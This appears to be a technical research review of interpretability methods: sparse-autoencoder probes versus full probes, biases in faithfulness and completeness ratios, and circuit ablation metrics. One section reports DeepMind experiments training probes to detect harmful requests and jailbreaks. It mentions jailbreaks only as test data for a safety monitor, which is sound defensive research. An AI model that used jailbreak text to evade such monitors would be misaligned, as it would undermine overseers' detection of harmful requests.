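The most favourable recent evidence for SAE probes comes from Goodfire, reporting on its own product. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agent. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained its probes on synthetic messages. On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations did, including attention probes.

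But the SAE probe received all 32,768 latents, eight times the number of raw activations. Its success is evidence that an SAE can put information into a more useful form, but it isn't evidence that fewer features predict better. The type of classifier may also have mattered. Goodfire used a random forest on the latents and boosted trees on the activations, after finding that these worked best. Both methods usually split on one input at a time, so they benefit when individual inputs are meaningful.

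The advantage was also limited. In tests on data like the training data, the SAE probe did better on Japanese and mixed-language messages but not on English ones. When training labels were wrong, it generally did better, even in English. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found the exact boundaries of personal information as well as the SAE probe did, and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because of the larger shift between training and test data, the smaller number of latents, the Japanese text, or the need to label each token.

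### Selected latents, random latents and the full activation

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* allows a fairer comparison, because both kinds of probe use the same tokens. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the four text-classification tasks, for probes that use mean activations over the first 64 tokens. Guessing would give about 35 per cent.

| Model | Top latent | Top 20 latents | Top 100 latents | Full probe | 20 random latents |
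|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 47.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 55.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 48.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 46.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 59.7 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 48.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 47.1 |

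The full probe was best for every model, though probes on 100 latents came within 1 to 4 points of it. Each task had several thousand training examples, so the full probe had enough data to use its extra inputs well.

Random latents did far worse than selected ones, whereas random neurons often do nearly as well as selected neurons. This is probably because most SAE latents are inactive on most texts, so 20 random ones rarely respond to anything relevant. So a high score for selected latents is better evidence that the selection matters than a similar score for selected neurons.

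A single latent that predicts a concept well is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the right concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs trained with some core parts frozen at their random starting values. The best single latent from these SAEs predicted concepts about as well as the best one from a fully trained SAE. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

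In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the choice of tokens affected accuracy more than the choice between a small and a full probe. Probes on 20 latents were 8 to 18 points less accurate when they used only the last token, while the gap between 20 latents and the full probe was 5 to 7 points.

The same experiments included a baseline with one feature, the first principal component. This component accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the models' middle layers, because a few coordinates take extremely large values. Yet a probe on it alone reached only 38 to 40 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing, and removing it from the full activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. For these tasks, explained variance would be an almost useless guide to which features help a probe.

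### Have newer SAEs closed the gap?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and saw a slight upward trend in probe scores that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a newer design on the same 113 datasets and found it only marginally better than existing SAEs. The design had shown clearer gains on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests with fewer probing tasks.

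Differences this small may not be reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked how consistently common tests rank SAEs. The most reliable of these was sae-probes, a version of small-probe testing, but even it did poorly at separating variants of one SAE design.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaces the SAE's encoder with a procedure that searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately. Probes on these codes scored 92.38, compared with 92.21 for both ordinary SAE codes and raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, they beat the full probe on six of eight datasets, and their average lead across all eight was 0.2 percentage points. The lead was consistent across runs but is too small to matter in practice.

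### The harmful-intent experiment

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for harmful help. They expected small SAE probes to have their main advantage on unfamiliar data, because a dense probe could pick up many accidental differences between harmful and harmless training prompts, while a probe on a few good latents would capture only the important concepts.

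The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources. Both included jailbreaks, which are text added to a harmful request to get a model to comply. The test set used jailbreaks that were not in the training set, as well as harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The full probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Probes on five or more SAE latents were also nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap. A full probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did slightly worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

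SAEs did help the team find flaws in the training data. While inspecting latents, the team found one that responded to question marks and realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. This improved the data for both kinds of probe, so the full probe's success on unfamiliar prompts was partly due to the SAE.

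### Should good latents have helped?

Samuel Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disputed what these results show about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human-understandable latents, with nothing missing, probes on a few of those latents might not generalise much better than full probes. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is. If he is right, the failures are evidence against the usefulness of interpretability for this task more than against SAEs in particular.

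Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind report and the 113-dataset paper, replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close to the full probe. To him, a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the SAEs were poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. He added that he had lost confidence in SAEs because of several failed applications, not this experiment alone.

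Another possibility, which a commenter on the DeepMind report suggested, is that the SAE correctly found the model's own concept of harm, but this concept differs slightly from the benchmark's. The full probe can learn the benchmark's definition from its labels, while a probe on a few latents has to approximate that definition with the concepts available. The SAE probe would then perform worse even though its latents described the model accurately.

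The researchers who ran the tests partly agree with Marks on the narrower point about perfect latents. Smith and colleagues write that they are now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a full probe on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues say even the model's "true" features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built from a known list of features, so a perfect SAE would have a latent for each feature. The best SAE detected the features with an F1 of about 0.88, while full probes trained on the activations averaged 0.974. SAE probes can therefore lose because of flaws in the SAE, as Nanda suspected. This doesn't refute Marks, whose argument concerns SAEs without such flaws.

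Marks would prefer a test in which people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on what the latents mean. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three of their shifted datasets. They took probes with eight latents, had a language model rank the latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and removed the least relevant. On two datasets, pruning to a single latent raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, but pruning failed on the third. The gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift, because many of the relevant latents did not generalize to the shifted data either.

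The statistics of small probes give some support to Marks. Leaving out features helps mainly by avoiding errors in a full probe's weights. In the harmful-intent experiment, the full probe was close to perfect, so even ideal latents could have improved on it only slightly. A fairer test of whether good latents help would use a task where the full probe makes many errors because it has too little data, and where a few latents are known to match the property.

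## How does the number of features distort probe-based faithfulness and completeness?

When training data is limited, many features usually make a chosen subset look better on both measures. The full probe scores too low, which inflates the subset's faithfulness. The probe on the remaining features, the complement, also scores too low, which makes the subset look complete. Both errors shrink as the training set grows, but they can be large at the sample sizes researchers often use.

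### Faithfulness in the worked example

In the worked example, 20 features account for 0.5 of the target's variance, the other 748 account for 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 is noise. Predicting the mean gives an R-squared of 0, so the floor is 0 and faithfulness is the small probe's R-squared divided by the full probe's. With unlimited data, faithfulness would be 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

The table shows the faithfulness that refitted probes would have on test data, calculated from their expected scores, and the expected R-squared of a probe on the complement. The ridge columns use the best penalty for each probe.

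| Training examples (n) | Faithfulness, no penalty | Faithfulness, ridge | Complement's R-squared, no penalty | Complement's R-squared, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.67 | 1.53 | −2.58 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 1.07 | 1.01 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| 20,000 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At n = 1,000, the unpenalised full probe has a negative R-squared, so the faithfulness ratio is meaningless. The small probe's faithfulness is −0.67, even though its score is close to the best it could achieve.

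The value of 1.07 at 3,000 examples looks suspicious, but the 0.94 at 5,000 looks ordinary even though it overstates the subset's share by 11 percentage points. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the full probe had enough data.

Statisticians who study variable importance separate the quantity they want from the one they measure. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the importance of a group of features as the predictive performance that the best possible predictor loses without them. This loss can't be negative. In these terms, population faithfulness is

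F = 1 − (importance of the omitted features) / (full score − floor)

so it can't exceed 1.

Fitted probes can break this limit. For squared error, *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (Zhao and Williamson, 2026) shows that the measured gap between the two probes equals the population gap, plus the small probe's estimation error, minus the full probe's. At 3,000 examples, the measured gap is 0.1000 + 0.0034 − 0.1377 = −0.0343. The omitted features therefore appear to have negative importance, which is equivalent to a faithfulness above 1.

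### Why the complement looks empty

Completeness here is the complement's score divided by the full probe's, and a low value means the subset leaves little out. The true value in the example is 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17. With 3,000 examples and no penalty, the estimate is −0.20 / 0.46, or −0.43.

The complement's probe has almost as many weights to estimate as the full probe, but its inputs exclude the 20 strong features, so their signal acts as extra noise. The effective noise variance is 0.9 for the complement and 0.4 for the full probe. The complement's expected R-squared stays below zero until there are about 7,500 training examples. A researcher who rounds negative scores up to zero would report the ideal completeness of 0 at any smaller sample size.

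At 1,000 examples, both scores are negative and their ratio is 3.5. Tuning the ridge penalty prevents such absurd values but doesn't remove the bias. With the best penalties, completeness at 3,000 examples is still 0.06, about a third of the true value.

### Redundant features

A misleading completeness score does more harm when features are redundant, because the complement then contains more signal that the score can miss. Suppose the 748 remaining features include noisy copies of the strong ones, so that they could explain 0.3 of the variance on their own, while the full set explains 0.6. The true completeness is then 0.5, so half of the predictable signal survives the removal of the chosen features. With 3,000 examples and no penalty, the complement's R-squared is 0.07 and completeness is measured as 0.15, which is close to the correct value for the original example without copies.

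Redundancy also keeps faithfulness above 1 at larger sample sizes, because the full probe needs more data to match the small one. If the 20 features can predict nearly all of the omitted signal, leaving only 0.01 unexplained, the true faithfulness is 0.98, but the measured value with 3,000 examples is 1.27.

With independent features, population faithfulness and completeness add up to 1. With redundant features, they can add up to more, because some of the signal is available from either set of features. In the example with copies, they add up to 1.33. Estimation error distorts this sum too much for it to be a convenient test for redundancy. In the original example, which has no redundancy, the measured values at 3,000 examples add up to 0.64.

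A better test is to fit small probes to the complement too. A researcher can pick the best 20 of the remaining 748 features, using the same selection method and training data as for the original 20. If the second set does nearly as well as the first, the first isn't complete, and finding this out doesn't take thousands of examples. Ridge can also reveal the copies if they lie along directions of high variance.

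Removing features one at a time is even less informative when the features are redundant. Zhao and Williamson studied 611 HIV viruses, each described by about 800 features of a surface protein, to find which features predict resistance to an antibody. When they refitted the model without one feature, the confidence interval for that feature's importance was wide and often included zero, but several groups of related features, such as those at the antibody's binding site, ranked clearly higher than others. Zhao and Williamson suggest that the information is spread across many correlated features, so removing any one of them loses little of it.

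### Fixed and refitted probes

A fixed probe avoids fitting new weights for each subset, but it keeps the weights, errors included, that the full probe learned with all 768 features.

For independent features with a variance of 1, Belkin and colleagues start their proof from a simple fact: the expected squared error of any linear probe is the noise variance plus the sum of the squared errors in its weights. Dropping a feature replaces the error in its estimated weight with the square of its true weight. A fixed probe that keeps k of p features therefore has an expected error of

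σ² + ω + k × σ² / (n − p − 1)

where ω is again the omitted signal. The table compares the R-squared of fixed and refitted probes in the original worked example, without a penalty.

| Training examples (n) | 20 features, refitted | 20 features, fixed | Complement, refitted | Complement, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.47 | −2.58 | −1.20 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
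| 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Fixed probes can therefore also produce scores above 100 per cent. At 1,000 examples, the full probe's R-squared is −0.73, but the same probe with 748 features switched off reaches 0.47. Switching them off loses 0.10 of signal but removes 1.30 of error caused by bad weights.

The complement performs better with the fixed probe than with a refitted one. The fixed probe learned the complement's weights while the strong features were present and accounted for their share of the target, so those weights contain less noise.

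In this setting, the fixed probe's scores on the subset and on the complement also add up exactly to the full probe's score. A faithfulness of 1.07 at 3,000 examples therefore comes with a completeness of −0.07. Both values mean that the full probe's weights for the other 748 features lower its score overall.

Correlated features break this pattern because errors in their weights tend to cancel. Suppose two features are nearly identical and the target equals either one. A full probe might give them weights of 3 and −2, which works well because the weights add up to 1. If the researcher drops the second feature, the fixed probe predicts three times the right value, and its R-squared falls to about −3. A refitted probe would give the remaining feature a weight of about 1. This helps explain why Durrani and colleagues' fixed probes did so much worse than their refitted ones on BERT's highly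 redundant neurons.

Some probes fall between the two types. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) examines one of these, a Gaussian probe that models how neuron activations are distributed for each label. To restrict the probe to a subset of neurons, a researcher deletes the others from its averages and correlations. This gives nearly the same result as refitting, without any new training. But the probe assumes that activations follow normal distributions, and this assumption fails badly for some properties.

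Fixed and refitted probes also measure different things. Zhao and Williamson call importance for a particular fitted model "extrinsic" and importance in the population "intrinsic". Keeping the probe fixed measures how much that probe relies on the subset. Refitting it comes closer to measuring how much information the subset contains, given enough data. Only the second measurement is about the representation, but a fixed probe is the natural choice for someone who has deployed it and wants to know how it works.

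### A protein circuit scored with a fixed probe

In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) used fixed probes to find circuits in ESM2-8M, a protein language model with 8 million parameters. Their method, ProtoMech, replaces the model's six MLP layers with transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer's output, with 3,200 latents per layer. For each protein family, they trained a logistic regression probe to recognise members from the last MLP layer's 320 outputs, averaged over the protein. They then gave the same probe the transcoders' imitation of those outputs.

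The average F1 was 0.92 with the original model, 0.82 with all the transcoders' latents, and 0.73 with circuits of about 150 latents. The circuits kept 79 per cent of the original model's F1 with 0.8 per cent of the latents.

The probe always receives 320 inputs, however small the circuit is, so smaller circuits can't gain the usual small-probe advantage of having fewer weights to learn. But the probe's weights may still be noisy. The smallest families in the main results had 50 members, and Tsui and colleagues added four non-members for each member and trained on 90 per cent of the total. That gives about 225 examples for 320 inputs, so without a regularisation penalty the probe could have fitted any labels. A circuit that removes variation along badly estimated directions could then improve the probe's score.

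The figure of 79 per cent depends heavily on when the search stopped. Tsui and colleagues ranked the latents by their estimated effect on the probe's output and added them 32 at a time. They stopped when the circuit reached 70 per cent of the original F1, or the score of the full replacement if that was lower, with a limit of 1,000 latents. This rule is designed to produce a result somewhat above 70 per cent. The number of latents needed is more informative, and it varied widely, with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 204.

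The ratio also doesn't account for the score a probe can get without any information about the protein. With one family member in every five proteins, a probe that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.33. Subtracting this from both scores lowers the circuits' share from 79 to about 68 per cent.

The ratio shows that a probe trained on the original model can still recognise most families from a very sparse approximation of that model's last MLP output. It doesn't show that 150 latents can do the task alone. The replacement model used attention outputs from a normal run of ESM2, so information from MLP computations outside the circuit could still reach the latents inside it.

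### Do the protein circuits remove noise?

Some circuits outscored the original model, ESM2, mostly on tasks where it did badly. For families on which ESM2's F1 was between 0.01 and 0.5, the average F1 was 0.39 for ESM2, 0.40 for the full replacement and 0.43 for the circuits. In a separate test, on predicting the effects of mutations, 37 per cent of circuits beat ESM2 where its rank correlation with the measurements was below 0.2. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the sparse latents filter out noise.

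That could be right, because dropping features can remove error from a fixed probe. But choosing families by their low original scores would produce some of this gain anyway, since a low score is partly bad luck on a particular test set, and not all of that luck need affect the circuit's score. The test sets could also be tiny. For a family of 50, only about 25 proteins were left after training, about five of them family members, and the validation set came out of those 25. The comparison of low-scoring families included even smaller families.

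The search adds to the problem because checking a circuit repeatedly and stopping at the first good score favours lucky scores. The paper states that all F1 scores came from the test set, so the scores that determined when to stop presumably did too. The circuits' scores also varied widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of 0.27. A fairer test would identify the low-scoring families on one set of proteins and compare the two scores on another.

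### Building the circuit with sparse regression

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the lasso to find the circuit itself. Its method, CircuitLasso, predicts each SAE latent in one layer from all the latents in an earlier layer, and the nonzero weights become the circuit's edges. A final regression predicts the label from the last layer's latents. The method needs only recorded activations, so it is much faster than intervening on the model.

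The circuit's quality therefore depends on the same statistics as a probe's. In their study of grammaticality in GPT-2 small, each layer had 32,768 latents, almost four for each of the 8,551 training sentences. Without a penalty, the final regression correctly classified 99.4 per cent of training sentences and 71.1 per cent of test sentences. With the penalty they chose, it correctly classified 95.7 per cent and 72.8 per cent. The strongest penalty left almost no weight on any latent, yet the regression still scored 69.1 per cent on the test set, presumably by nearly always giving the more common answer.

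If 69.1 per cent is the floor, the chosen regression's gain is 3.6 points and the unpenalised one's is 2.0. Dividing the first gain by the second gives a "faithfulness" of about 1.85, although the two accuracies differ by only 1.7 points. Yin and colleagues don't report this ratio, and it would be a poor measure. The dataset has 10,657 sentences, which leaves at most 2,106 for testing, so each accuracy has a standard error of at least a percentage point. Yin and colleagues also chose the penalty by its test accuracy, which slightly favours the chosen regression.

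Yin and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness on the training sentences. Scoring probes on their own training data biases the ratios in the opposite direction. In the worked example with 1,000 examples and no penalty, the full probe's training R-squared is 0.91, against 0.51 for the small probe and 0.77 for the complement. Faithfulness is then 0.56 instead of 0.83, and completeness is 0.85 instead of 0.17. The full probe never scores below the other two on training data, but only because it fits the noise best. Yin and colleagues' main scores come from switching off latents in the language model, so this arithmetic doesn't directly apply to those scores. It matters more for their second test, which deleted edges from a regression fitted to the training sentences.

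The lasso tends to keep only one of several near-identical features, which could also leave gaps in a circuit. On 16 small synthetic models with known circuits, CircuitLasso found 40 per cent of the true edges on average, against 49 per cent for the best intervention-based method that Yin and colleagues tested. Missed edges accounted for 81 per cent of CircuitLasso's errors.

Another experiment shows how much refitting can change the assessment of the same features. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were correlated, then removed the latents related to gender. They tested it on biographies in which gender did not predict profession. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, next to that of a reference classifier trained on balanced biographies.

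| Model | Fixed classifier | Retrained classifier | Reference classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 90.5 | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.5 | 96.9 | 95.7 |

On Gemma-2-2B, retraining raised accuracy by nearly 18 points without adding any features. The retrained classifier beat the reference classifier on two models and tied with it on the third, although the paper describes the reference as an upper bound. The reference is also a fitted classifier, so its score only estimates what balanced data allows and isn't a strict limit.

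### Choosing features or k on the test data

Researchers often try several subset sizes and report the best score. Suppose ten sizes have the same true accuracy and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 0.01. The best of the ten will be about 0.015 too high on average. Scores from the same test examples are correlated, so the real bias is usually smaller. But the full probe is scored only once, so its score lacks this bias, and faithfulness divides the bias by the full probe's accuracy above the floor. A bias of 0.015 adds about 0.04 to faithfulness if the full probe is 0.35 above the floor, and 0.3 if it is only 0.05 above.

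Choosing the features using the test data is worse. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 examples and 768 features that have nothing to do with the target. The researcher picks the 20 features most correlated with the target across all 1,000 examples, trains a probe on half of them and tests it on the other half. The probe's expected test R-squared is about 0.07. If the researcher had picked the features using only the training half, the expected score would be well below zero. Splitting the data before training the probe isn't enough, because the feature ranking is part of the training.

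The choice of probe can also affect how good a ranking seems. Antverg and Belinkov compared rankings of 768 neurons in a multilingual version of BERT, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In some cases, a probe given neurons in random or worst-first order was more accurate than another probe given its own best-first ranking. They therefore recommend testing each ranking with more than one probe.

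### When the denominator is small

Test-set noise matters more when the full probe's accuracy is barely above the floor. In the example that introduced the problem, the floor is 0.50, the full probe's accuracy is 0.85 and the small probe's is 0.90. With 1,000 test examples and a correlation of about 0.5 between the two probes' errors, faithfulness is 1.14 with a standard error of 0.03.

Now suppose the accuracies are 0.55 and 0.56. Faithfulness is 1.20, which looks like a larger reversal, but its standard error is about 0.35. The small probe's true gain might be anywhere from half to nearly twice the full probe's gain. When the denominator is this uncertain, the ratio's distribution is also skewed, so a symmetric interval is only a rough guide.

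The denominator of a faithfulness ratio can be negative in real experiments. For some properties in Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the Gaussian probe became less accurate as it received more neurons and eventually did worse than always guessing the most common label. They attribute this to neurons that don't follow a normal distribution, so the cause is a wrong assumption and not just a shortage of data. Whatever the cause, a faithfulness ratio with that probe's score on all neurons as its denominator would be meaningless.

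Averaging ratios across tasks can hide the problem, because one task with a tiny denominator can dominate the mean. Dividing the average gain of the small probes by the average gain of the full ones is safer, as is reporting the difference in scores alongside each ratio.

### Nested splits and the paired bootstrap

Nested splits prevent selection from biasing the score. The researcher sets aside an outer test set and makes every choice, including the feature ranking, k and each probe's penalty, on the remaining data, usually by splitting it again. They then refit the small, full and complement probes and score each once on the outer test set. Repeating this with different outer test sets uses all the data, although the selected features may differ each time.

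*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) splits the data into two halves. In a simulated example, it used the first half to select variables with the lasso, which chose 17, only 5 of them relevant. It then used the second half, which had played no part in the selection, to compute confidence intervals for how much worse the predictions became without each variable. The paper also recommends stricter intervals when there are many variables to test.

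A paired bootstrap measures the uncertainty that comes from the test set. It draws test examples at random, with replacement, to make a new test set of the original size, then scores both probes on it and calculates the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the ratios gives a confidence interval. Using the same examples for both probes matters because they tend to misclassify the same ones. In the case with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.90, treating the scores as independent would raise the standard error from 0.03 to 0.05. If the ratio's denominator is close to zero or negative in many of the new test sets, the researcher should report the difference instead of the ratio.

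This interval describes the two probes as trained and doesn't correct for a full probe that had too little training data. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and 60 features, Zhao and Williamson used ensembles of random forests to estimate the importance of one feature. The estimates were too low, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true population value in at most 8 per cent of runs. More test data would have narrowed the intervals without correcting the underestimate.

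To account for the uncertainty from training, a researcher has to draw new training sets and repeat the whole procedure, including feature selection. Varying the size of the training set also exposes the bias. In the worked example without a penalty, faithfulness falls from 1.07 to 0.94 as the training set grows from 3,000 to 5,000 examples, but only from 0.88 to 0.86 as it grows from 10,000 to 20,000.

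Probe accuracy also varies with the choice of features. *Geometric Stability* (2026) measures this variation across 170 vision models by training probes on random halves of the features while keeping the training and test examples the same. Repeating the procedure with random subsets of k features would show whether a chosen subset's faithfulness is unusual for its size.

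## Why do circuits score above 100 per cent when no probe is trained?

In an ordinary circuit test, researchers switch off part of a trained model and measure how well the rest performs. They don't fit any weights to labels during the test, so a shortage of training examples can't lower the full model's score the way it can lower a full probe's. The full model can still score lower than one of its own circuits, usually because some parts outside the circuit make the model favour the right answer less.

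### How removing parts raises the score

The logit difference is a sum of contributions from the model's components. Suppose some components add a total of 6 and others subtract a total of 2, so the full model scores 4. A circuit that keeps components contributing 5 of the 6 points, and none of the opposing components, scores 5. If the empty circuit scores 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 5/4, or 125 per cent. Real components also interact, so removing one can change what the others contribute.

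A newly trained probe can learn to give little weight to unhelpful parts of a representation, but the full model has to run with the weights it already has, so its unhelpful components still affect the output. A fixed probe has the same limitation, but its harmful weights were estimation errors, while a language model's opposing components may do something useful.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) showed Qwen3-4B sentences with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" and had it label a new sentence. They found 24 attention heads, which they call brakes, that make the model less likely to choose the label it saw most recently. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages raised the log-probability margin of the right label over the wrong one by 1.39 nats (units of natural logarithm), nearly tripling it. Doing the same to 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats. But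 without the brakes, the model favoured whichever label came last. The brakes therefore lower the average margin but make the model less sensitive to the order of its examples.

Gao and Gao then kept 189 heads, including brakes, and replaced every other head's output at the final position with its output on a similar prompt. The margin rose from 0.55 to 1.44 nats for one kind of label and from 1.14 to 2.40 for another. When they kept no heads, the margins were about −0.14 and 0.19, so the usual formula gives a faithfulness of about 2.3 in both cases. They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It can do the task from that position, but its margin for the right label is much larger than the full model's.

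### The garden-path circuits

Hanna and Mueller (2024) report an earlier case in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure but turn out to have another. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes "the bill" the object of "signed", or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause.

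Hanna and Mueller looked for the SAE latents that most affected Pythia-70M's preference between such continuations. For sentences like the one about the politician, they found a circuit of 65 latents with a faithfulness of 3.48. For sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", which could also continue with "was", they found 155 latents with a faithfulness of 0.20.

They took both scores as signs that important latents were missing. They had kept latents with large effects in either direction, but thought the first circuit still lacked many that favoured the garden-path reading. When they lowered the threshold for including a latent, faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, and came close only with many hundreds of latents. This supports their view that the circuits were incomplete, though it doesn't show that the missing latents all had effects in the same direction.

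The averaging method may also have contributed to the 3.48. Hanna and Mueller computed a ratio for each sentence and averaged the ratios. With only 24 sentences of each type, a few on which the full model barely differed from the empty circuit could have raised the average a lot. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the same sentence type gave a faithfulness of 0.23, so the overshoot isn't a general property of these sentences.

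### What replaces the missing parts?

Researchers have to replace an ablated component's output with something. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on one other prompt. Zero ablation erases all the information in the output, including information that all the prompts share. The other two methods keep the shared information, but resampling can also bring in evidence for a wrong answer.

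*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, includes a test in which a model must identify which of three sports a named athlete plays. With everything ablated, mean ablation gave about 33 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample ablation gave 0 per cent, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete who played a different sport. The floor in the faithfulness formula therefore also depends on the type of ablation.

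The ablation also helps define the task, so different ablations can have different correct circuits. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny model compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the correct circuit must include the connection. Resampling leaves the information intact, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the correct circuit for resampling can omit the connection.

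A badly chosen replacement can by itself raise a score above 100 per cent. In an early version of their test, Gao and Gao resampled from the same prompt with a different pair of labels. A circuit of 79 heads then seemed to beat the full model by 0.49 nats on one kind of label, but with a properly matched prompt it fell short by 0.28 nats. When they used averages over ordinary text as the replacement, their chosen heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all.

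### How 87 per cent became 150

Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing sentences with the right name recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They described the circuit as a set of connections (edges) between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads (nodes). The heads they kept could therefore exchange information along connections outside the proposed circuit.

Miller and colleagues ablated those connections as well, and the circuit then recovered close to 150 per cent. Removing the connections raised the score, so they presumably lowered the logit difference on balance. This stricter test better matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, but the circuit reproduces the model less well under it, with a logit difference that is off by about 50 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the original test.

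Other small changes also changed the score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position, instead of only those the circuit leaves out, also lowered the score. Using more prompts to compute the replacement averages raised it. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

### Why single prompts exceed 10,000 per cent

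The figure of 87 per cent is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's. Calculating the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.05, or 0.98, while averaging the separate ratios, 0.75 and 10, gives 5.4.

Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can score this high without being extreme if the model's logit difference is close to zero. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000 per cent. Recent work such as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids most of this problem by using a ratio of averages.

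In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied where the extreme values come from. They measured the distance between faithfulness and 1, so a perfect match scores 0. For one prompt about verb agreement, GPT-2 small's circuit had a distance of 0.27 with 31 edges and about 80 at some larger edge counts. Extreme values remained even when each prompt had its own circuit. The worst ones usually occurred on prompts where the model's own response was close to zero, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than elsewhere. Wu and colleagues therefore regard most of this variation as harmless.

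Miller and colleagues are more worried, because scores also vary widely across ordinary prompts. For the name-completion circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can then match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. The outliers come mostly from division, but the wide spread among typical prompts is harder to dismiss.

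### Is 150 per cent a success?

A score of 150 per cent is a good result when the aim is to find the parts that help a model do a task, but it is as far off as 50 per cent when the aim is to explain the model's behaviour. The full model is less confident than the circuit because the circuit leaves out the parts that lower the model's confidence.

This is why Mueller and colleagues summarise performance and distance from the model separately. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using the distance when the aim is to explain the full algorithm, including cases where the model's behaviour is undesirable.

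*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the distance can penalize a method for correctly identifying strong opposing components. Such a method adds them to its circuits early, which lowers faithfulness and increases the distance. This is a fair criticism of scores for small circuits, since adding a real part of the mechanism can move the total further from the model's until other parts balance it. But if we ignored opposing components, we couldn't explain why the model is less confident than the circuit.

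Neither summary measures how much the model relies on the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a version of the removal test for completeness, which compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from ablating every candidate component. It caps this score at 1, even if removing the circuit does more damage.

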